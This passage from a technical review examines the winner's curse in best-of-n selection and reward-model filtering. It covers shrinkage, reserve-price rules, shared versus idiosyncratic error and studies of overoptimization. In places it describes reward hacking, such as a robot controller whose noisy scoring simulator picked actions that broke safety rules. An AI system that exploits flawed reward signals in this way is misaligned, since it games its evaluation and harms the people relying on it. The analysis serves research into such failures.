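No published work seems to derive a correction for reward models from a model of auctions. Arbuzov includes auctions as one case of maximum selection but doesn't model strategic bidding. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on AI alignment, uses an auction to introduce its subject, then turns to the optimizer's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, mention auctions only as an earlier example of the problem and take their methods from statistics. The remedies used in auctions have counterparts in best-of-n, but not all of these counterparts improve the choice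 of response.

The simplest correction is to reduce every bid by the same amount, and by more when there are more bidders. The same company still wins, but it pays less. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, a quality variance of 1 and an idiosyncratic error variance of 1, the selected candidate's score overstates its quality by 1.25 points on average. Subtracting 1.25 from every score removes this average overstatement but doesn't change the ranking, because the deduction, like any shared error, cancels when candidates are compared.

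This correction is still useful for reporting results. Without it, raising n increases the scores of the selected answers by more than their quality improves. But it is only right on average, and it can mislead when a developer compares winners from pools of different sizes. Suppose the best of four answers scores 2.0 points above the policy's average, and the best of another 16 answers to the same prompt scores 2.3 above it. Subtracting the average deductions, 0.73 and 1.25, would put the first answer ahead. Yet if the same policy wrote both answers and the same reward model scored them, the second has the higher expected quality, at 1.15 above average compared with 1.00 for the first.

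More refined methods also don't change which option is selected. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the "zoom correction", which gives valid statistical conclusions about the selected option's performance. It adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any form of dependence between the candidates' errors. Bastani and colleagues point out that such corrections fix the evaluation but can't improve an ineffective choice.

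### Shrinking uncertain scores more

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before choosing, the decision-maker combines each estimate with a prior, which is a distribution of the values such options usually have. This pulls each estimate towards the prior's average, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. The ranking of the options can therefore change if some estimates are less reliable than others, but it stays the same if all are equally reliable and share the same prior.

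Taking the maximum favours unreliable estimates. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item of common value, one of whom knows its value exactly. If all ten bid their estimates, the informed bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens once in 512 auctions. In another calculation, the ten bidders differ only in how noisy their estimates are. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the time and the noisiest wins 20.5%. Likewise, if several answers are equally good, best-of-n tends to pick one that the reward model scores unreliably.

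A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's work, gives an example in which shrinkage changes the choice. Ten boxes of coins each have a label estimating their contents. One label says 50 and is accurate. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest says 60. Picking the box with the highest label therefore yields five fewer coins than picking the accurately labeled one.

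Suppose the chooser believes that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The die error has a variance of 66.5, so the label of 60 shrinks to

45 + [25 / (25 + 66.5)] · (60 − 45) ≈ 49.1

and the box labelled 50 wins. If the chooser instead believes that the standard deviation is 10, the label of 60 shrinks only to about 54, and the chooser picks the wrong box. The remedy depends on knowing both how much true values vary and how unreliable each estimate is.

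For a reward model, that means estimating the size of its error on each answer. Pessimistic scoring similarly deducts more from answers unlike the training data, whereas HedgeTune limits how strongly the system selects on the score. A deduction for uncertainty won't catch an answer that the reward model overrates with confidence. Arbital raises a related worry that searches over very many options tend to find whatever flaws the prior or the uncertainty estimates contain. The essay also lists conditions under which the optimizer's curse is less of a problem, including "mostly correlated and little uncorrelated noise".

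Shared error affects shrinkage in a way that Hu and Tang (2026) work out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small set of test questions. Every rewrite faces the same questions and the same current instruction, so part of the error is common to all of them. Suppose that b(x) averages zero over prompts and has variance σ_b². In the notation used for best-of-n, with s̄ for the mean score of the n candidates, their formula becomes

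E[q_k | all scores] = μ + λ(s_k − s̄) + [σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e² + nσ_b²)] · (s̄ − μ)

where λ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²). The middle term shrinks a candidate's lead over the others. The last term estimates how good the whole set is, and it is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking.

With 16 candidates, quality and idiosyncratic error variances of 1, and a shared error variance of 3, the fraction in the last term is 0.02. If the mean score is 2 points above μ, the formula attributes only 0.04 of those points to better answers and the rest to error. Without shared error, it would attribute 1 point to better answers. In this case the losing scores do help to estimate the winner's quality, because they provide information about b(x).

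Shrinkage corrected the estimate well in Hu and Tang's data. With 16 test questions, the best rewrite's true lead over the average rewrite was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. In a test on recorded runs, also with 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought their mean to within 0.6 points of the true mean.

### Rejecting every candidate

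A seller can set a reserve price and keep the item if no bid reaches it. Similarly, a best-of-n system can reject all the candidates when even the best one is probably worse than some alternative. It could then give a standard reply, generate more answers, or ask a person.

Hu and Tang derive such a rule for a single round of self-improvement, in which the alternative is to keep the current instruction. The best policy is to find the rewrite with the highest expected true gain and adopt it only if that gain is positive. If the errors are independent, this means requiring a measured gain of more than

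−μ · (error variance) / (variance of true gains)

where μ is now the average true gain of a proposed rewrite. Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the error variance is four times the variance of the true gains. A rewrite should then have to beat the current instruction by more than 8 points. Simply accepting any measured improvement is optimal only if μ is zero. In most of Hu and Tang's experiments it was well below zero. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements.

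In a preregistered study, however, neither a calibrated version of the rule nor a rule that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions beat simple acceptance over whole runs. One possible reason is that the loops reused the same test questions in every round. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, so the next rewrite has to beat that score. Simple acceptance would then already include a kind of reserve price. Hu and Tang call this mechanism lock-in, but they did not isolate its effect.

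A reserve price, like any fixed threshold, lets shared error affect the outcome. Even if the shared error b(x) averages zero over all prompts, it tends to be positive for the prompts that pass the threshold. The winner's curse then includes shared error, though this part comes from selection among prompts rather than among candidates.

This effect can be large even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider a harmful change whose true effect is one standard deviation of the measurement error below zero. The measurement is unbiased, but when the change appears beneficial, the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

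### Checking with new information

Milgrom and Weber showed in 1982 that publishing information about the item raises the seller's expected revenue in equilibrium, a result known as the linkage principle. Each bidder bids as though they had the highest estimate, since they win only if they do. For bidders who don't have it, the published information is good news on average, so they raise their bids, and the top bidder has to bid more to stay ahead. The prediction doesn't require a common value, and Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) tested it in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* with bidders who knew their own values exactly.

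In their 1986 experiments, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest of the private estimates. Revenue rose in groups of three or four bidders, though by only 38% of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it fell by $1.79 per auction, although theory predicted a rise of $1.78. They argue that the larger groups were suffering from the winner's curse, and that the announcement brought the most optimistic bidder back towards the true value.

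Only this correction carries over to reward models, since candidates don't raise their scores in response to news. The equivalent of news is an independent check, such as running the code in an answer or asking a person to compare the best few. Learning that the reward model overrates every answer to legal questions corrects the quality estimates but doesn't change which answer is chosen. Checking only the winner has the same effect, unless the developer rejects it after a bad result. A check improves the choice directly only if it provides different information about different candidates. With 16 candidates, a quality variance of 1 and an idiosyncratic error variance of 4, best-of-n raises expected quality by 0.79. Averaging each score with an equally noisy but independent second score increases that gain to 1.02.

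Fresh data alone can correct the estimate. In Hu and Tang's preregistered study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on held-out questions. With a reused set of 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The average bias in the reported improvement disappeared when the first and last instructions were tested on 64 questions never used for selection, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

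A second model may not be an independent check, even if it is trained on separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines research that uses predictive models both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. The paper includes a simulated programme that assigns refugees to cities. By design, no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves, but the usual methods still reported gains of around 60%.

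Splitting the data removes the overlap in random noise between the two models, but both can still have the same systematic bias. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large, even though the models are accurate on held-out data and train on separate samples. Similarly, if two reward models both overrate long answers, the second would give a high score to the long answer that the first selected, even if they shared no training data.

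## How real reward scores divide within and between prompts

Shared error does no harm in best-of-n, so it matters how much of a real reward model's error is shared. Researchers have measured something close to this by scoring several answers to each of many prompts, then comparing how much the scores vary between prompts with how much they vary among answers to the same prompt. Often half or more of the variation is between prompts. Some of that is shared error, but some reflects real differences in quality, because some prompts get better answers than others. The distinction matters most when answers to different prompts are compared with each other, for example to select a training set.

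### Splitting the variance of scores

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 8 and 6 to two answers to one prompt, and 4 and 2 to two answers to another. The prompt means are 7 and 3. Each is 2 points from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between prompts is 4. Each score is 1 point from its own prompt's mean, so the variance within prompts is 1. The total variance is the sum of the two, 5, and 80% of it is between prompts.

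That 80% might contain no error at all. Perhaps the first prompt is easy, and its answers really deserve 8 and 6 while the others deserve 4 and 2. Or perhaps both prompts have answers worth 6 and 4, and the reward model adds two points for the first prompt and takes off two for the second. The scores are identical in both cases. In symbols, with q̄(x) for the mean quality of the answers to prompt x,

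Variance between prompts = Var(q̄ + b)

Variance within prompts = Var((q − q̄) + e)

Differences in real quality contribute to both the within-prompt and between-prompt parts of the scores. To split the error alone, a researcher needs a quality label for every answer, on the same scale as the scores. Subtracting the label from the score gives each answer's error, which can then be split in the same way as the scores, though noise in the labels complicates this.

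With few answers per prompt, the prompt means also differ by chance. With four answers per prompt, chance alone gives the means a variance equal to a quarter of the within-prompt variance. The intraclass correlation corrects for this by subtracting the variance expected from chance. If the prompts hardly differ, the estimated between-prompt share of the variance can be slightly negative.

The share also depends on which prompts the researcher picks. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares MT-Bench, a set of varied questions, with MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions in which judges grade every session on the same criteria. The variance between scenarios is roughly 10 to 100 times smaller on MindEval because its scenarios are about equally difficult.

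*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 55% of score variance to differences between questions and 45% to variation within them. The 45% measures how much a judge's score changes when it grades the same answer again, not how scores differ between candidates. This randomness affects each candidate separately, so it belongs to e. Its standard deviation was about 0.60 points, while the average gaps between competing answers were 0.19 to 0.36 points. The paper treats the other 55% as real differences in quality, which assumes that the judges made no shared errors.

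Generalizability theory, a statistical framework for test scores, distinguishes *relative* error from *absolute* error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that relative error includes only the components that change the rank order, while absolute error also includes those that shift every score up or down. Best-of-n depends only on relative error.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices within prompts

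Landesberg measured both parts for a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, three from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. For labels, the study used quality scores released with the data and took them as given.

Across all the answers, scores and labels had a correlation of 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's mean from both, the correlation fell to 0.27. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Landesberg calls this percentage *recovery*. The judge's highest-scored answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

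The gap between the correlations arises because most of the variance lies between prompts: 74% for the judge and 81% for the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two parts:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

The weights are 0.77 and 0.22, so r_between must be about 0.53, and the within-prompt part contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. With the same variance shares, a judge whose within-prompt scores were pure noise would have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that tracked quality perfectly within each prompt would reach only 0.63. Nearly the whole range of best-of-n performance, from useless to perfect, therefore corresponds to overall correlations between 0.41 and 0.63.

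Landesberg also proves that the overall correlation does not determine recovery, because for any correlation between 0 and 1, one can construct data with any level of recovery. In practice, rescaling five judges' scores with an order-preserving calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 percentage points).

The published figures are enough for a rough split of the error itself, if the labels count as true quality. Within prompts, a one-point difference in label went with a difference of 0.18 points in the judge's score. Set the labels' total variance to 1, and this slope, together with the correlations and shares, gives

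Shared error variance ≈ 0.25 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.58

Idiosyncratic error variance ≈ 0.09 + 0.19 − 2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.21

In each line, the first term is the judge's variance, the second is the labels' variance, and the third is twice their covariance. Nearly three-quarters of the error variance is shared, which is harmless to best-of-n. Much of that shared error comes from compression, because the judge's prompt means vary far less than the labels' do. The idiosyncratic quarter can still leave the choice close to random, because it slightly exceeds the variance in quality among the four candidates (0.19).

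Under the normal model used earlier for best-of-n, the best possible gain is σ_q · m_n and the actual gain is σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²) · m_n. Recovery is the actual gain divided by the best possible gain, or σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²), which equals the within-prompt correlation between score and quality. The normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, six points more than the judge achieved. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to tied scores.

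Four other judges and the newer GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on a sample of 500 of these prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The gap is largest for Claude Sonnet 4, which has a recovery of 48% and a correlation of 0.42. Better models are also much better at choosing, and all five judges are well behind the best models of late 2026.

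The results depend as much on the candidate answers as on the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, though it was no better at telling the good answers apart. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%. A pilot on only 24 prompts, with four answers drawn from a single model as is usual for best-of-n, had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of 2%.

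A larger comparison supports the advice to test reward models within prompts. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) uses 14 reward models to pick from 32 answers to each question on five benchmarks with checkable answers, and compares how well different statistics rank the reward models by their actual regret. Accuracy on pairs of answers to the same question had a median score of 0.86 across benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement with the ranking by regret, while the overall correlation scored 0.64. In 30 of the 70 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the reward model did worse than always picking the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight.

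### Ties and direct comparison

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the labels tied on 16%. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the system had to choose between them at random.

This happens more because the judge gives similar answers the same few scores than because of the number of levels. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, reducing continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Averaging five scores for each answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% on 500 prompts, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

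Asking the judge, GPT-5, which of two answers is better, instead of comparing its scores for them, reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Among the 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but different labels, the judge expressed a preference 98% of the time and was right about 79% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises the recovery figures.

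The benefit did not carry over reliably to four candidates. When a judge compared every pair of candidates, recovery was 12%, against 26% with plain scores, for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 69% against 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. In a third test, on 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51% with comparisons and 21% with plain scores, but almost none of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons. GPT-5's recovery with plain scores was 80% in the 40-prompt trial but 21% in the main study, so the trial's exact figures deserve little weight.

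### When answers to different prompts compete

Developers often filter training data by scoring a large pool of answers to many prompts with a reward model and keeping, for example, the top 30%. Answers to different prompts compete with each other, so adding a constant to one prompt's scores moves all of that prompt's answers up or down the ranking. Leaderboards have the same problem if different models answer different prompts, but the constants cancel if every model answers the same ones.

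Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, proposed testing reward models on this task directly, by keeping a fixed fraction of a pool by score and measuring the average quality of the kept answers with human ratings or exact checks. Their main pool was HelpSteer, with four answers to each of 378 prompts. One person rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The sets kept by six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. A random choice would average 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

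Most of the shortfall came from comparisons between prompts. The researchers calculated the best set each reward model could have kept by taking more answers from some prompts and fewer from others, without changing its order within any prompt. That set would have been 0.36 to 0.48 points better than the actual one. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. These figures somewhat overstate the possible gains in true quality, because the best possible set benefits from ratings that are high by chance.

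Across 18 reward models and judges, 45% to 65% of the score variance on HelpSteer lay between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings. The excess looks like shared error, but random noise in the human ratings also lowers their between-prompt share. Correcting for that noise raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the raters are assumed to be. At 55%, little of the excess remains.

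On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two answers per prompt, the six main models had shares of 34% to 64%, while the human share was −1%, effectively zero. The human share was probably this low partly because people rated the two answers in sequence. If they judged each answer partly against the other, their ratings would lose information about which prompts got better answers overall. The two datasets also differ in their answers and raters, and the researchers could not separate these causes.

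Another test replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." The scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same question resemble each other. But the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating, which had been 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Clustering alone is therefore weak evidence that the scores track quality. A large between-prompt share doesn't mean the filter is bad either, because adding a different constant for each prompt can produce almost any share without changing the rankings within prompts.

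### Training a reward model on prompt means

To find out whether the prompt-level part of a score matters for filtering, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski varied it in training. They trained small Qwen3 models to predict ratings by minimising squared error. For the answers to one prompt, that error splits in the familiar way:

Mean squared error = (mean score − mean rating)² + mean of e²

The first term is b(x)², with the ratings used as a proxy for true quality. The researchers trained three versions of the model with the same data, settings and starting weights, on 5,239 prompts with four answers each. One version trained on the full expression, so it learned the correct mean for each prompt. Another trained on means shuffled among the prompts. The third trained without the first term, so nothing in its training penalised shared error. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random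 seeds and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts.

| Model size and training target | Mean rating of the 30% kept | Pairs ordered correctly within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, no means | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion, correct means | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled means | 3.175 | 73.7% |
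| 0.6 billion, no means | 3.202 | 74.2% |

With every seed, the models trained on correct means kept better answers than the models trained without means, by 0.10 to 0.12 points. At the larger size, they captured 52% of the possible improvement over random selection, while the others captured 39%. But the models trained without means ordered answers within prompts slightly better, so a developer who used the usual pairwise benchmark to choose between them would pick the models that filter worse.

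Ordinary preference training showed a similar weakness. The researchers trained another set of models on HelpSteer2's preference pairs, some with the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves the prompt offset undetermined, and some on the individual ratings. At the larger model size, the Bradley–Terry models kept answers in filtering that were rated 0.18 points lower than those kept by the models trained on ratings. In best-of-four they were only 0.016 points behind, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of model did not rank answers identically within prompts, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate shared error. But the loss was 11 times as large in filtering as in best-of-four, which is the pattern shared error would produce.

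### Why subtracting the prompt mean can hurt

If shared error distorts comparisons between prompts, an obvious remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on HelpSteer. They used two small language models to generate 12 new answers to each prompt, scored those answers, and subtracted their mean score from the score of every candidate for that prompt. This doesn't change the order of candidates within a prompt.

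Subtraction made filtering worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. For the model with the largest loss, it replaced half of the kept answers. The replaced answers had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65. Because only half of the kept answers changed, the overall average fell by half of that difference, or 0.33 points. Filtering also got worse for two closed judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

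This is because a prompt's mean score contains both q̄(x) and b(x). Subtracting the mean removes the shared error, but also the information that one prompt's answers are better than another's. In HelpSteer, the third of prompts with the best answers lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places after subtraction, and the third with the worst answers gained 28 to 91.

The normal model shows when the trade is worthwhile. Let σ_p² be the variance of mean quality between prompts and σ_b² the variance of shared error, and suppose that all the components are independent. Keeping the top 30% of a large pool then raises average quality by

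Raw scores: 1.16 · (σ_p² + σ_q²) / √(σ_p² + σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e²)

Prompt mean subtracted: 1.16 · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

The factor 1.16 is the average of the top 30% of a standard normal distribution. If all four variances are 1, using raw scores gives a gain of 1.16 and subtraction gives 0.82. If the shared error variance is 3, raw scores still give the larger gain, 0.95. Subtraction gives a larger gain only when the shared error variance exceeds 5, five times the real variance between prompts. If prompts don't differ in quality at all, any amount of shared error makes subtraction better.

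HelpSteer2 is close to that last case, since its human ratings hardly differ between prompts. There the researchers subtracted the score of the prompt's other answer from each answer's score. This improved the rank correlation with the ratings for five of seven reward models, but it did not improve the average rating of the kept answers for any of them. The other answer's score is a poor estimate of the prompt mean because it includes that answer's own quality and error, so an answer can be kept just because the other one was bad. In the normal model with no real difference between prompts, this subtraction neither helps nor hurts when half of the score variance lies between prompts, which is roughly the share for these reward models.

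The researchers also tried subtracting only part of the prompt mean. They chose the fraction on one half of the HelpSteer prompts and applied it to the other half. In the main analysis, the best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth. Fitting separate weights to the prompt mean and to each answer's deviation from it did not clearly help either, with changes ranging from −0.011 to +0.018 points.

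Results on other data mostly agreed. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, subtraction lowered the pass rate of kept answers by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered coverage of key facts for five of six reward models, though the evidence was clear for only four. The size of the loss depended on which language models wrote the 12 reference answers. The reference answers were two to three times as long as the HelpSteer candidates, so their mean score also reflected how each reward model scores longer answers.

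Training only on pairs could have left a reward model's offsets arbitrary, so it is surprising that the prompt mean carries good information. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) finds that the offsets are at least regular, since a simple linear model can predict the average reward of a language model's answers from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. The paper suggests that this regularity comes from building reward models out of pretrained language models. It uses the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, a comparison in which b(x) cancels. Predictable offsets may still be inaccurate, because shared errors can be just as regular.

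Splitting each HelpSteer prompt's four answers into two pairs gives a direct check on the accuracy of the prompt means. The reward models' mean score for one pair correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 with the mean human rating of the other pair. The human ratings of the two pairs correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models' prompt means reflect a good part of the real difference between prompts.

Even when the mean score for each prompt is useful, a score threshold set on one dataset may not transfer to another. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of answers on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

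### Predicting losses after optimization

If choices depend on how answers to the same prompt are ranked, a test with more answers per prompt should predict those choices better. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested this with ten reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained each on a copy of the data with a different fraction of its preference labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the measure of true quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For every pairing, they optimized a policy against the substitute, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then divided the policy's gain in true quality by the gain from optimizing against the true model.

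Accuracy on pairs predicted this ratio moderately well. On the prompts of RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. In a separate test with newly sampled answers, using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These improvements are smaller than the spread between repeated samples, though other measures based on five answers also did better than the two-answer test. How closely the scores matched actual preference probabilities barely predicted the ratio, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

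For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers held the number of comparisons fixed and simulated annotators who made mistakes, extra answers per prompt still improved predictions for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

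For best-of-n, accuracy on one category of prompt, such as code or mathematics, tended to be the best predictor of losses in that category. This pattern disappeared for PPO. The researchers suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO because it trains one set of weights on all of them. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so an error on one prompt cannot affect another.

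Reward models with similar accuracy also differed in how much overoptimization they caused. When one model served as the measure of true quality, best-of-n against the others produced almost no fall in quality as n grew, but when another model served as the measure, quality fell for nearly all of them.

A variance split is also limited as a predictor of training because it describes only the answers the researcher collected, and training changes the answers. As in the earlier example of long answers, a flaw that is shared while all the answers are alike becomes idiosyncratic once they differ. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar gap between benchmark scores and training results. Reward models built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompt, did well on its benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged behind in PPO.

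Landesberg ran no training and describes any extension of the results to reinforcement learning as an analogy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made one attempt to test how filtering affects a trained policy. They filtered a pool of preference data by raw scores and by scores with the prompt mean subtracted, which gave two quite different training sets, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each. Neither of their two judges preferred one resulting model to the other, and both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the original model. But the judges could easily have missed a real difference, because they gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places on only 22% to 27% of prompts in one case and 8% to 12% in the other.

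## Experiments that pick the best of n answers

In a best-of-n experiment, the researcher keeps the policy fixed, increases n, and checks whether the selected answers get better or worse. The cancellation proof implies that any fall in quality must come from idiosyncratic error. Most of these experiments rely on whatever errors the reward model makes, so they can't show which property of the error lowers quality. A few add an error of known form, which makes them better tests.

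### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Take all the answers a policy might write to a prompt, and let u be an answer's score percentile, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard formula for the average quality of the selected answer:

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

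The factor n·u^(n−1) is the probability density of the highest of n random percentiles. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 1% of answers, so a reward model that works well on the other 99% can still select poor answers. Adding b(x) to every score doesn't change the percentiles, so it doesn't change the curve of quality against n.

Gui and colleagues prove that this curve can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that it has no more peaks and dips than Q. How soon the curve falls depends on where the bad answers rank. A flaw in the top 0.01% of answers affects at most 1% of selections at n = 100, so a test at that n would probably miss it.

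### Adding errors of a known form

Gui and colleagues simulated candidates with qualities spread evenly around zero and gave each one an independent error. They tried six levels of correlation between score and quality, with n up to 512 and 20,000 sets of candidates per setting. Normally distributed error never made quality fall. Laplace error, which has somewhat heavier tails, made the improvement level off. Quality clearly fell in 24 of the 54 main settings, all with heavy-tailed errors from Student's t-distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom. A higher correlation delayed and reduced the fall but didn't prevent it.

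Normal error did harm in some settings where its size depended on the quality of the answer. In 12 more settings, the error averaged zero at every level of quality, but its spread changed with quality. When good answers had the larger errors, quality was still rising at n = 512. When bad answers had the larger errors, quality clearly fell in four of six settings, and in the worst case the selected answers were worse than random ones. In one of the settings where quality fell, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

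These simulations isolate idiosyncratic error, since the scores contain no other kind. But the researchers chose its shape, and real errors may look different.

A robotics experiment comes closest to a controlled test with a real policy. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and selected the best one. The researchers introduced errors only into this scoring simulator, leaving the policy and the simulated world unchanged.

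One error added independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to the predicted coordinates of objects. Two others made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table covers 60 tasks with ten runs each.

| Scoring simulator | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| No added error | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
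| Noise in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Position noise removed nearly all the benefit of selection, while the faulty arm dynamics preserved at least two-thirds of the gain in safe completion. That would make sense if much of the dynamics error is shared, because a simulator that exaggerates movement does so for every candidate. But the two errors weren't matched in size, and a difference of four points between two rows could be chance. Khattar and colleagues also didn't test adding the same amount to every candidate's score.

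Averaged over all tasks, selection with a faulty simulator still helped a little. Performance clearly fell in some tasks, which the researchers picked out because they showed the effect. In one, the robot had to place a frying pan. With position noise, the selected actions' predicted reward rose from 0.119 at n = 5 to 0.196 at n = 75, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In another task, the robot's safe handovers of a soda can fell from five in ten runs to one in ten.

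In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues reused the same saved candidates but selected only among those that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A safety filter can't remove these actions if it relies on the same faulty predictions.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

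When an answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Suppose the scores of correct answers to a problem are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Shared error shifts both means equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Correct answers all have the same quality, as do incorrect ones, so σ_c and σ_w measure only idiosyncratic error.

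The means matter most when there are few candidates, so a second candidate helps if μ_c is above μ_w. As n grows, the spreads matter more, because the highest of n normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Which mean is higher and which spread is larger together determine which of four phases applies.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Keeps rising towards 100% |
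| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Keeps falling towards zero |

Overoptimization is the case where correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the wider spread. Setting the two groups' typical maximum scores equal gives a rough turning point:

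n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

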